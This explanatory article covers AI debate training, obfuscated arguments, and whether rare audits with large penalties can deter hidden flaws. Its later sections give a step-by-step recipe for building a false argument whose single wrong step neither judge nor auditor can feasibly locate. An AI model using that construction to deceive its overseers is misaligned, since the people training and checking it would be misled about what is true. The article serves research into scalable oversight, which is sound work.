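# Audit probability and detection probability for hidden flaws in AI debate

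## AI debate, arguments with hidden flaws, and the idea of punishing after an audit

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI models argue for competing answers, a judge (a person, or a weaker model standing in for one) decides which argued better, and the verdict sets the models' rewards. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how a weak supervisor can give accurate feedback to a stronger system. Researchers now use debate to train language models, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

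A known weakness of AI debate is that a model can sometimes win with a long argument for a false answer, because neither the judge nor the opposing model can find the mistake in it. One possible remedy, drawn from the economics of crime, is to examine a few debates far more closely than the judge did and punish any proven dishonesty so severely that cheating is not worth the risk. Its success depends on how likely a close examination is to find the mistake, and for some arguments that likelihood is very low.

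### How a debate trains a model

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then the judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum and usually played by two copies of the same model, which keeps the sides evenly matched. Over many games, training makes the model more likely to play in ways that win. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. After training, a user can ask the model for its answer without running a debate.

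A single verdict therefore matters mostly as a training signal. Beth Barnes, who ran early experiments on debate, told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP that a transcript gives its reader good grounds to believe the winner only if the loser would have raised any strong objection that existed. Debate depends on that condition. Irving and colleagues express it as the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, and they say that whether the claim is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

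Their own evidence came from a toy experiment in which two programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, before a judge that saw only six of its pixels. The judge named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 percent of the time when the debaters chose them and the lying side had to commit to its false digit in advance. That is a large gain, but each program could try out 10,000 continuations before every move, and no debater can search a real argument in words that thoroughly.

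Debates can be short because they follow one line of argument. In an example from the 2018 paper, two debaters are asked where someone should go on vacation, and one proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They don't discuss the beaches or the weather. The full justification for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows a single branch until it reaches a statement simple enough for the judge to decide. If strong opponents chose the branch, the result is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game of Go between professionals is evidence about their opening moves.

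A counting problem, also from Irving and colleagues, shows the mechanism more exactly. Suppose a debater gives a false figure for the number of primes below one trillion. The debater must also give a figure for each half of the range, and the two must add up to the total, so at least one of them is also false. The opponent picks a half with a false figure, and the debater splits that half in the same way. After about forty rounds, the dispute is about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check the addition and test that number.

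This works only if the opponent picks the half with the false figure every time. If it picks a half whose figure is true, the remaining rounds can only confirm that figure, and the lie goes undetected. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge of modest ability can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory however long it runs. But their proof sets no limit on the debaters' computing power, so the opponent can always identify the false half, which a real model may not be able to do.

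*Debate update*, a 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano, describes what happened when people played the game with explicit rules for descending the tree. In each round the debaters make claims and object to each other's claims, one disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. A debater who wants to choose the next claim must give up a small part of its score. Barnes explained to Filan that a debater who knows where the opponent's mistake lies can do this several times, because reaching the mistake wins the points back, while a debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing points without reaching a mistake. Without this penalty, a losing debater could force a draw by steering the debate onto a pointless side issue. Barnes considered forced draws as bad as losses, because a method that always ends in a draw is unusable.

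### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The rules dealt with several kinds of cheating, including evasive answers and definitions that shift between rounds. Barnes and Christiano then found one they could not fix, the obfuscated argument. This is an argument for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater can feasibly tell which. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument is so large that no simple search is likely to find a wrong step. The honest debater, who argues for the true answer, can therefore say only that each step has some small chance of being wrong.

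Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Computers can quickly establish that such a number is composite, meaning that it has smaller factors, without finding those factors. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 is composite. The honest debater says yes, reports the result of a quick test, and supplies a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says no, picks some number X, and claims both that there is no prime factor below X and that there is no prime factor above X. If both claims were true, RSA-2048 would be prime. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but doesn't know which to attack.

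The post's example needs a restriction that the post omits: the second claim should cover only factors between X and the number's square root. One of the two primes lies below the square root and the other above it, so without this restriction the honest debater could always name a false claim by checking whether X is above or below the square root. With the restriction, exactly one claim is false, and anyone who could reliably identify it for any X could find the smaller factor by repeatedly halving the range, using about a thousand answers. Nobody is known to be able to do that. According to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, the public factoring record is 896 bits, while this number has 2,048. In November 2026, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048, but Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048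 Cracking Claim*, reported no public evidence of it.

So the honest debater can correctly say that one of the two steps is wrong, but not which one. The dishonest debater can make the same kind of complaint about the honest side's proof, claiming that it contains a mistake but is too long for anyone to find it. If the judge accepts such complaints, a dishonest debater can defeat any sufficiently long sound argument, but if the judge rejects them, the obfuscated argument stands. Checking a few steps barely helps, because all the steps in the sound argument are correct and so are almost all the steps in the obfuscated one.

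Deducting score for choosing the next claim makes an obfuscated argument even harder on the honest debater, who suffers the loss the rules intended for a cheat. It gives up part of its score to examine a branch and finds only a correct step. If it declines to give up the score, the debate ends with the false argument unrefuted. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a forced draw, since under the older rules a debater who cannot identify a flaw in the opponent's argument loses. Even a draw is bad for training, because if a false answer gets the same reward as a true one, the reward no longer pushes the model toward the truth.

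Barnes and Christiano do not think that RSA-2048 itself would defeat a debate, and they are right, because the two arguments look quite different. A proof that a primality test works is short compared with a search for factors, and the honest debater might well persuade the judge that the opponent would have found any mistake in it by now. This is a good defense whenever the judge has reason to believe it. An obfuscated argument is a problem when the honest debater has no such defense, either because the sound argument is also too long to check or because the debater's confidence rests on experience that the judge does not share.

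It is less clear how often that happens. The 2020 experiments used physics problems, such as how the water level changes when icebergs containing different things melt. People who knew physics debated, and the judges were paid online workers who had passed a critical reasoning test but missed at least one easy physics question. Barnes and Christiano thought that a dishonest debater could build a hard-to-distinguish obfuscated argument for every problem they studied. The honest arguments were sprawling too. The two that they mapped already had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree written out, and the debaters' confidence in the claims at the end points differed by at most a few percentage points, about 100 percent against 96. To side with the honest debater there, a judge who found the physics hard would often have needed to be at least 99 percent sure.

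This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. Barnes told Filan that the team had mostly looked such arguments over and judged them convincing, and had not firmly established the effect in experiments. Later researchers have still taken the problem seriously. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an opponent who can do no better than guess at random and so cannot point the judge to the false claim. Buhl and colleagues' whole safety argument depends on a protocol that avoids the problem. They hope to get one from prover-estimator debate, a newer set of rules in which one side assigns probabilities to the other's claims. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (October 2026), Guan, Kalai and colleagues still gave obfuscated arguments as their example of debate's limitations.

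### Auditing a few debates and punishing hard

If the judge cannot catch a dishonest debater during the debate, an audit might do so afterwards. Most debates would end with the ordinary verdict, but the trainers would pick a small share of finished debates at random for an audit. Experts, or a model with far more computing power, would then examine each of these debates much more closely than the judge had time to. If the audit proved that a debater had argued dishonestly, that debater would lose the reward for winning and receive a large additional penalty. The debaters could not know in advance which debates the trainers would pick.

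Punishing after an audit is appealing because having experts closely examine every debate in a training run would be too expensive. Trainers might be able to afford an audit of one debate in a thousand, and they could make up for the rarity with a larger penalty, which costs almost nothing because it is only a number subtracted from a reward in training.

Nobody seems to have published this scheme for debate itself, but its reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker. He argued in 1968 that an offender weighs the gain from a crime against the chance of getting caught and the severity of the punishment, so an authority can make up for a lower chance of catching offenders with a harsher punishment, or the reverse. The closest work to this scheme is *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, in which Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply Becker's argument to the training of AI models.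 They add that the argument applies even if a model doesn't think about rewards, because they say a penalty "deters" a behavior if training makes the behavior less probable.

In the protocol that Agarwal and colleagues sketch, one model answers a question and a second, cheap to run, flags answers that look wrong. An expensive expert reviewer checks every flagged answer and a random share of the unflagged ones. The random draw happens after the answer and the flagging decision are final, and neither model can see it. If the reviewer finds that an unflagged answer is wrong, both models can be penalized, the first for the error and the second for missing it. Debate is one way to conduct the expensive review in this design, whereas auditing debates would make the debate itself the subject of the review.

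In their experiment on programming problems, the share of samples in which a small coding model submitted a wrong solution fell from about 62 percent to 29 percent during training, while it stayed near 60 percent under fixed rewards. Part of the improvement came from the model declining to answer problems it would probably have got wrong, which is a good outcome. But wrong programs were identified during training by running them against tests, even when the second model had missed the bug. Agarwal and colleagues call this kind of feedback unusually clean.

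*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) looks even more encouraging for rare audits. In its setup, AI agents submit reports made up of claims of fixed types, and an audit may check as little as one type, drawn at random. These minimal spot-checks kept outcomes about as safe as full audits did, but the flaws they deterred were detectable inconsistencies, meaning claims that fail whenever someone checks them.

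Both results resemble ticket inspection on a train. Checking a passenger takes seconds and almost always exposes one without a ticket. The railway therefore only has to decide how many passengers to check and how large to make the fine, and checking few passengers but fining heavily can work well.

An auditor may be unable to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Suppose the debate about RSA-2048 is audited, and the penalty requires the auditor to show which of the dishonest debater's two claims is false. The auditor has a room full of computers and a month, where the judge had ten minutes. But identifying the false claim requires doing part of the work of factoring the number, and a month is nowhere near enough. Auditing every debate or multiplying the penalty by a thousand would not help if no auditor could ever impose it. Deterrence by audit therefore needs a rule for what happens when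 an audit finds nothing, a problem ticket inspectors hardly ever face.

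## Why the chance of an audit is only half of deterrence

How rarely an audit can find the flaw before deterrence fails is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a debater could win a debate it would otherwise lose by arguing dishonestly, and call the extra reward it expects from doing so uncaught G. The trainers audit a share a of all debates (the audit probability). An audit of a flawed argument finds what the penalty requires with probability d (the detection probability). When that happens the debater loses F, which includes the reward for winning as well as anything the trainers subtract on top. The debater loses nothing unless the audit takes place and also succeeds, so its expected penalty is a × d × F. Dishonesty does not pay when

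a × d × F ≥ G, or equivalently F ≥ G / (a × d).

If the trainers only take back the winnings, the penalty F is about equal to the gain G, which deters hiding flaws only if they audit every debate and every audit finds the flaw. If some debates go unaudited or some audits miss the flaw, the trainers need to add a further penalty.

If G = 1, the trainers audit one debate in a hundred, and an audit finds the flaw nine times in ten, the penalty F must be at least about 111. That is large for a game worth one point, but not outlandish. If an audit finds the flaw only one time in 10,000, F must be 1,000,000 at the same audit rate. Auditing every debate would take a hundred times as many audits and reduce the required penalty only to 10,000. The table gives the smallest penalty that deters when G = 1.

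| Audit probability (a) | d = 90% | d = 1% | d = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,111 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 111 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| every debate | 1.1 | 100 | 10,000 |

Trainers choose the audit probability *a* when they set their budget. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* outlines a plan for future training in which people design the rules of the debate and audit the results instead of grading a model's outputs. They can decide how many audits to run, but not how many will succeed.

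### One probability for two events

The formula expresses the same trade-off between probability and severity as Becker's *Crime and punishment* (1968). Convicting more offenders requires spending on police and courts, whereas a larger fine costs society almost nothing. If offenders care only about their average loss (that is, they are risk neutral), a government can halve the probability of conviction, double the fine and get the same number of offenses for less money. Becker concluded that in this case the government should lower the probability arbitrarily close to zero and raise the fine to match. *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2011) quotes Kolm's 1973 phrase for this, "hang offenders with probability zero."

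*Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) compares two fines. A $4,000 fine with a 25 percent chance of detection has an expected value of $1,000, and so does a $10,000 fine with a 10 percent chance. Both deter a risk-neutral offender equally well, but the second needs much less policing.

This simple case may fit trained debaters better than it fits people. Becker thought the evidence on serious crime suggested that offenders like risk and therefore respond more to a change in the probability of punishment than to a proportional change in its severity. Under Barnes and Christiano's rules, debaters train to maximize their expected score, so only the product of probability and penalty should matter to them.

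Most of this literature, though, uses a single probability for both the inspection and its success. For Becker it is the chance that an offense ends in a conviction, so it covers discovery, arrest and trial. *Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Garoupa, 2000) likewise uses one symbol for "detection and conviction." Even the term "audit probability" can mislead. In *Tight Samurai Accountant* (2025), a theoretical paper about a principal who cannot see how much money an agent holds, it means the chance of obtaining conclusive evidence, which is a × d rather than a.

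Treating the chance of an audit and the chance that an audit finds the flaw as a single probability does little harm as long as spending raises both. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, assume that the probability of detection always rises with spending, though by less and less, which is reasonable for speeding or illegal parking. With a hidden flaw, more spending pays for more audits but perhaps leads to hardly any more findings. Trainers who audited one debate in a hundred and treated that as the probability of detection would set the penalty F at 100. If d, the chance that an audit finds the flaw, were 1 in 10,000, their penalty would be too small by a factor of 10,000.

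Tax researchers have had more reason to separate the chance of an audit from the chance that it detects evasion, since an inspector can examine a return and still miss an offshore account. In an experiment, Alm and McKee (2006), *Audit Certainty, Audit Productivity, and Taxpayer Compliance*, told some participants in advance that they would be audited and others that they would not. They also told participants an audit's productivity, or the fraction of unreported income it would discover. Rablen (2014), in *Audit probability versus effectiveness*, modeled a tax authority with a fixed budget that must choose between many shallow audits and a few thorough ones. Rablen notes that the standard model of tax evasion assumes every audit is fully effective.

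Rablen dropped that assumption but kept a weaker one, that an audit with enough labor can detect everything. This is plausible for undeclared income, which tends to leave traces in somebody's accounts. It is much less plausible for an argument like the one about the factors of RSA-2048, which nobody could supply enough labor to check in practice.

A tax audit can also find part of what a taxpayer hid, whereas an audit that must locate a particular false step either finds it or doesn't. Rablen observes that when audits are all-or-nothing, a change in their effectiveness has the same effect as an equivalent change in the audit probability, provided taxpayers combine the two chances correctly. This is why the formula multiplies a by d. Even so, trainers cannot always make up for a low d with a higher a.

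### Two ceilings

The trainers can raise a only until it reaches one, when they audit every debate. After that, they can raise only F, which also has a limit.

In law, the limit on a fine is usually the offender's wealth, since a court cannot collect $10 million from someone who owns $50,000. Polinsky and Shavell note that Becker did not formally consider such a limit. Once the model includes one, the cheapest policy for risk-neutral offenders is to set the fine at their entire wealth, and the chance of being caught can no longer fall to zero. Garoupa imagines sanctions limited to one penny, in which case a government would spend hardly anything on catching people. Politics also limits fines, because it is hard to impose a ruinous one for an offense the public considers minor. Rablen cites a survey in which people ranked tax evasion as only slightly more serious than stealing a bicycle.

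The usable range of penalties is finite, because reinforcement learning works poorly with an enormous penalty that is almost never applied. This limit holds even though a trainer can set any penalty and a model in training has no wealth to cap it. Shrinking the reward for winning does not get around the limit, because deterrence depends on the ratio of the penalty F to the gain G.

If every debate is audited and the penalty is the largest usable one, Fmax, then d, the chance that an audit finds the flaw, must be at least G/Fmax to deter dishonesty. If d is lower, no audit rate deters. For G = 1 and Fmax = 1,000, an audit must find the flaw at least one time in a thousand. If it finds the flaw only one time in 10,000, a debater certain of being audited would still benefit from dishonesty, with an expected gain of 1 and an expected penalty of 0.1. Similarly, in Rablen's model, evasion pays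 even for a taxpayer who faces an audit when audit effectiveness multiplied by the fine rate is less than one.

Falling slightly short of the threshold is probably worse in training than in law enforcement. People differ in what they gain from an offense, so a weak penalty still deters those who have little to gain. Kaplow (1989) argues in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* that even for acts society would like to eliminate, deterring everyone often costs more than it is worth. A training run, by contrast, repeatedly adjusts one model. If dishonesty still raises the model's average reward after penalties, training keeps pushing the model toward it, though less strongly.

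Buhl and colleagues therefore want a debate game in which no dishonest answer would earn a debater more reward. This standard is demanding for audits because it depends on the detection probability d for the best-hidden flaw a debater can produce. The average d across all flawed arguments could be high even if audits rarely caught one kind, and debaters could keep using that kind. A large penalty also gives debaters a reason to hide flaws better.

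### What the detection probability leaves out

Machine-learning researchers would call d a true-positive rate. *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk about using automated lie detectors to help label training data, uses that term. Whether such training produced honest models depended on several details of the setup, including this rate. But d describes only audits of flawed arguments, and deterrence also depends on what happens to sound arguments.

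An audit that condemns a sound argument is a false alarm. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate the two kinds of error with police who stop drivers at random and test their blood alcohol. The chance of a stop corresponds to a, and the chance that the test catches a drunk driver corresponds to d. There is also some chance, call it e, that the test condemns a sober driver. Honest debaters then face an expected penalty of their own, a × e × F, which cancels part of the advantage of honesty. The condition becomes

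a × (d − e) × F ≥ G.

With d at 90 percent and e at 1 percent, the correction hardly matters. With d at 1 in 10,000, a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 removes deterrence entirely, however large the penalty. That error rate would be excellent for a blood-alcohol test. Auditors might achieve it if they imposed the penalty only for a wrong step that a computer could check, but expert judgment alone seems unlikely to be that reliable.

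A finding must also lead to punishment, and accountants have long treated this as a separate step. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach in a client's accounting system and reports it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, list this as one of the two most cited definitions, although Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, still find little agreement on what the term means. DeAngelo's definition has no counterpart to a because it starts from an audit already under way. Discovery corresponds to d. Accountants consider reporting separately because the client pays the auditor and may not want the breach known.

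In debate training, the auditor works for the trainers and a program can subtract the penalty automatically, so a finding should nearly always lead to punishment. This could change if the penalties became enormous. Polinsky and Shavell mention that severe sanctions may make juries less willing to convict. Similarly, an auditor who knows that a finding carries a million-point penalty might demand stronger proof.

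Finally, behavior depends on the probability that an offender believes in, which may differ from the true one. Taxpayers seem to learn from audits. The laboratory experiment in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance* (Kasper and Alm) found that effective audits made people more compliant afterward and ineffective ones made them less so. The basic economic model of tax compliance assumes that taxpayers already know the audit rate and the penalties, so an audit gives them no new information (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025).

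A debater's nearest equivalent to a belief is usually the habits its rewards have produced. When an audit finds nothing, the debater keeps its reward for winning, which strengthens the habit that led to the win. If a × d, the chance that a dishonest debate is audited and its flaw detected, is one in a million and a training run contains 100,000 dishonest debates, there is about a 90 percent chance that the penalty never occurs, in which case its size has no effect on what the model learns from its rewards.

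### The case against relying on penalties

The argument that audits and penalties cannot deter hidden flaws depends on four premises. If all four are true, no audit rate is high enough.

1. Deterrence requires a × d × F to reach G. This would be false for a debater that stayed honest for some reason other than expected reward, perhaps because of earlier training, or for one that weighed a rare disaster more heavily than its average cost. The requirement would also become trivial if the rules of debate removed the gain from dishonesty. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed rules intended to do this. Under certain stability assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. If G is zero, nobody needs a penalty.

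2. For an obfuscated flaw, d is close to zero. To support the conclusion it must in fact be below G/Fmax, so evidence that audits find such flaws more often than that would refute the premise. Barnes and Christiano describe two kinds of argument for which checking steps at random is good enough: those small enough that the search would find a single flaw, and those robust enough to be correct unless they contain many flaws. If most of the arguments that matter were of these kinds, the premise would lose its force. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no such argument behind them.

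3. F has an upper limit relative to G. With d at 1 in 10,000, the premise would fail if a training run remained stable, and the model still learned from it, with penalties at least 10,000 times the reward for winning. It might also fail for a model that understood the rules and responded to a penalty it had never suffered, since a stated penalty can be any size. But ordinary training would work against that caution every time a dishonest argument won and went unpunished.

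4. No finding except the location of the flaw can trigger the penalty. A workable rule that punished on other evidence would refute this, and it would do so by raising d, because d counts whatever finding the penalty requires. In the RSA-2048 debate, for example, an auditor who cannot tell which claim is false can still show that the number is composite. This looks like the weakest premise of the four, because the trainers write the penalty rule themselves.

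## How likely an audit is to find the flawed step

Let d be the chance that an audit of a flawed argument finds the flaw. The claim that d can be close to zero depends on how a dishonest debater can build such an argument. In an appendix to their post, Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how to split an argument for a false conclusion into any number of steps, exactly one of which is false. Their method makes it possible to calculate d.

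### A tree with one false claim

Suppose a dishonest debater has to defend a false statement F. It picks another statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false. Then it makes two claims:

- A
- A implies F

In logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the claims "A" and "A implies F" is false. The false one is "A implies F" if A is true, and "A" if it isn't. Both debaters can work this out, but neither knows whether A is true, so the honest one doesn't know which claim to attack.

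The opponent may challenge either claim, so the debater needs an argument for each. To defend "A", it picks another even-odds statement B and makes these claims:

- B implies A
- (B implies A) implies A

To defend "A implies F", it picks an even-odds statement C and does the same:

- C implies (A implies F)
- (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F)

The two claims supporting A amount to "A is true or B is false" and "A is true or B is true". B can't be both true and false, so if both claims hold, A is true. The two claims supporting "A implies F" work the same way. Only one of the four claims is false, and which one depends on facts that neither debater knows.

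| A is | and | so the only false claim is |
|---|---|---|
| true | C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| true | C is false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |
| false | B is true | B implies A |
| false | B is false | (B implies A) implies A |

The debater can keep splitting claims in this way. A true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim always splits into one true and one false. After n levels, the tree therefore ends in 2^n claims, exactly one of which is false. The false claim is equally likely to be any of them.

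The nested form is essential. If the debater defended A with plain "B" and "B implies A", B could be false even when A was true, so new false claims would enter the tree at every level. In a deep tree built that way from new statements, each equally likely to be true or false, about a third of the end claims would be false, and an auditor who checked ten of them would almost certainly find a false one. "B implies A" avoids this because it is always true when A is true, and has an even chance of being true when A is false.

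Barnes and Christiano's recipe for arguments in ordinary language follows the same pattern. The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if that answer is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would claim. After repeating this many times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

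### Checking steps at random

Suppose an argument has N end claims, one of them false, and an auditor with no idea where the flaw lies checks k of them. If the auditor always recognizes a false claim on reading it, the chance of finding the flaw is the share of claims checked:

d = k / N.

With 20 levels, N is 1,048,576, so 100 checks find the flaw about one time in 10,500. With 40 levels, N is about 1.1 trillion, and the same 100 checks find it about one time in 11 billion. Even if the trainers audited every debate, the penalty with 40 levels would have to be at least 11 billion times the gain.

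| Levels | End claims | d with 100 checks | d with 1 million checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10% | 100% |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 in 10,500 | 95% |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 1,100 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 1 in 11 billion | 1 in 1.1 million |

The extra levels add little work for the dishonest debater. A debate follows one path down the tree, so 20 levels take about 20 rounds and 40 levels take about 40. At two claims per round, the debater states only 80 claims in the 40-round debate and never writes out the other trillion in the tree. Each additional round halves d unless the auditor doubles the number of checks.

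*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, reaches the same result using an argument with fewer levels. In its version of the factoring example, the dishonest debater divides all the possible factors of a number into many intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no prime factor. At most two of these claims are false, and the opponent has to check every interval to be sure of finding one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the general problem as a strategy that takes the dishonest side little computation but forces the honest side to solve an intractable problem to win. An auditor who must name the false step faces the same problem.

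### What a clue is worth

An auditor with some idea of where to look can do far better than k/N. Anyone who could tell whether A is true would know which half of the tree contains the flaw. Settling B or C would narrow it to a quarter, and after 20 such answers the auditor would have found the one false claim among a million. The honest debater in the prime-counting example finds the lie by the same halving. The flaw stays hidden because the dishonest debater picks statements for the forks that nobody can settle, not just because the tree is large.

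Even weak clues about where the flaw is would make an audit much more likely to find it. Suppose that at each fork, the auditor has a 70 percent chance of guessing correctly which branch contains the flaw, independently of the other guesses, and then checks the 100 end claims most likely to contain it, given those guesses. With 20 levels, d rises from 1 in 10,500 to about 1 in 50. With 40 levels, it rises from 1 in 11 billion to about 1 in 54,000. However, a debater can still lower d by adding levels.

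Whether auditors would have such clues depends on the subject. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that spotting a bug by reading code is hard, but that a reviewer can often estimate from the code's structure where bugs are likely. The flawed physics arguments from the 2020 experiments gave fewer clues. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw in them without looking over every claim, and at all the early forks it was unclear which half contained the mistake. An auditor's guesses at those forks would be right about 50 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

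The honest debater can't direct the auditor to the flaw, because all it knows for certain is that one exists. Barnes and Christiano's rules let it express this exactly, because each answer is conditional on the opponent's earlier answers. It can say that A has a 50 percent chance of being true, and that "A implies F" has no chance of being true if A is, but the auditor still has to search both branches.

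An honest debater may also have a vaguer suspicion. One reply below the post describes an expert who has solved many physics problems and feels that a certain approach will make things messy, but can't justify that feeling to a lay judge. An auditor with the same training might share the feeling, which is one reason to have experts conduct audits. The result of the calculation above depends heavily on how often such a feeling points to the right branch, which is unknown.

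### Dividing a fixed budget

Trainers with a fixed budget can audit many debates lightly or a few thoroughly. Suppose the budget allows an average of 100 checks per debate, and dishonest arguments have 20 levels. Trainers could make 100 checks in every debate and find the flaw one time in 10,500. Or they could audit one debate in 10,500, check every claim, and always find the flaw. A dishonest debater is caught equally often either way, so the required penalty is the same. As long as d rises in proportion to the work put into an audit, the required penalty depends only on the total amount of work.

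An auditor with clues about where the flaw is does better to make fewer checks per debate and audit more debates, because the most likely places are checked first and each further check is less likely to find the flaw. With 20 levels, guesses that are right 70 percent of the time at each level, and an average budget of one check per debate, checking every debate once would catch about one dishonest debater in 1,250. Spending 100 checks on one debate in a hundred would catch about one in 5,200.

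Other searches find nothing until the auditor has done a large amount of work, so a few thorough audits are better than many small ones. For example, the number field sieve, the fastest known method for factoring large numbers of this kind, must collect an enormous set of numerical relations before it yields the factors. A comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes an "extremely wide gap between nothing and finding a prime factor." If factoring a number takes 30 years of computing on one graphics processor (30 GPU-years), then 30 audits of one GPU-year each find nothing, while one audit of 30 GPU-years finds the factors. Audits of ordinary arguments probably have a threshold too, though a milder one, because an auditor must understand an argument before usefully checking any of it.

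The same comment contrasts factoring with requests to find the best example of something, where more work gradually produces better answers. For most such requests, the opponent can beat a poor answer by using more resources than the debater, and trainers can check whether giving one side more resources changes the verdict. Being more thorough would steadily improve the results for these requests.

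If the work needed doubles with every level, neither way of dividing the budget helps for long. Trainers who pool the budget for a thousand debates to audit one can check a thousand times as many claims, but this covers only ten more levels, which the debater can cancel by adding ten rounds. The audit probability also falls to one in a thousand, so the penalty must be at least a thousand times the gain even when an audit is certain to find the flaw.

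Those ten levels are still useful. Barnes and Christiano point out that if trainers could check every step of every argument, they wouldn't need a complicated debate. Both sides could write out their whole proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them. Rare audits extend complete checking to arguments up to about a thousand times larger, which are too long to check every time but short enough to check occasionally. Within that range, auditing a few debates and punishing severely can work much as occasional ticket checks and heavy fines do on trains.

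### Hardness is an assumption

All these estimates assume that the auditor has no cleverer way to search. Nobody has proved this for a realistic obfuscated argument, and doing so would be difficult. A false step is usually easy to confirm once someone points to it, at least if a computer can check the steps. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and the P versus NP question is whether a computer can also solve all of them quickly. If there is a practical method for doing so, an auditor could use it to find the flaw in any argument with machine-checkable steps. The question was still open on December 5, 2026 (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). Even a proof that P and NP differ would show only that some cases are hard, and those might not include the arguments debaters actually make.

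In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of simple conditions, grows exponentially with the number of values. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof, followed within days by simpler proofs from other researchers. The refutation removes one reason to think that finding a hidden flaw must take exponential work, but it doesn't make the search practical, because a running time can grow more slowly than any exponential and still be too long to be practical.

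An assessment of another AI result illustrates the difference. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some newer encryption standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, concludes that security would grow much more slowly with size than experts had believed. But against the current standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already far from feasible, so d would be unchanged for an auditor with a realistic budget.

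The recent factoring records raised d, the probability that an audit finds the flawed step, without any new mathematics. *New RSA number factored* reported on September 3, 2026, that Eric Lu had announced the factors of the 862-bit RSA-260 that day. On September 19, Stephen Weis factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with Anthropic's Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). Eisele says Weis used Claude to adapt existing software to graphics processors, and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Before that, an auditor had little chance of finding the false step in an obfuscated argument about RSA-896, but an auditor with the same software and 30 GPU-years of computing time would now be sure to find it.

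The dishonest debater could respond by choosing a longer number. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous monitoring site, extrapolates that RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896 with the same method, or roughly a trillion GPU-years. The standard formula for the number field sieve's running time gives the same ratio, but it is a rough guide for numbers so different in length, and it applies only if nobody finds a better method.

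Someone may have found better methods for related problems. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of their unreleased models had turned up flaws in some of the encryption used online. The flaws are mathematical, and they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies did not name the affected systems. On December 2, US agencies had said that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the government's advice that the discoveries probably affect 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for encryption, and that RSA might be safe for now (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

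So a laboratory's best model may be able to find more in an audit than public knowledge suggests. But it would help only to the extent that it is stronger than the debater. If the two are about equally capable, the debater can choose a problem that is hard for both. An auditor with much more computing power has an advantage, but by the earlier arithmetic, a thousand times more computing power adds only ten levels when the search is exponential.

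### The physics arguments were small enough to check

The honest arguments in the human physics debates, though unfinished, had a few dozen claims, and none of the arguments came close to a million. If a complete tree had 100 claims and one flaw, an audit that checked 25 claims would find the flaw one time in four. A team of experts could check all 100 in a few days.

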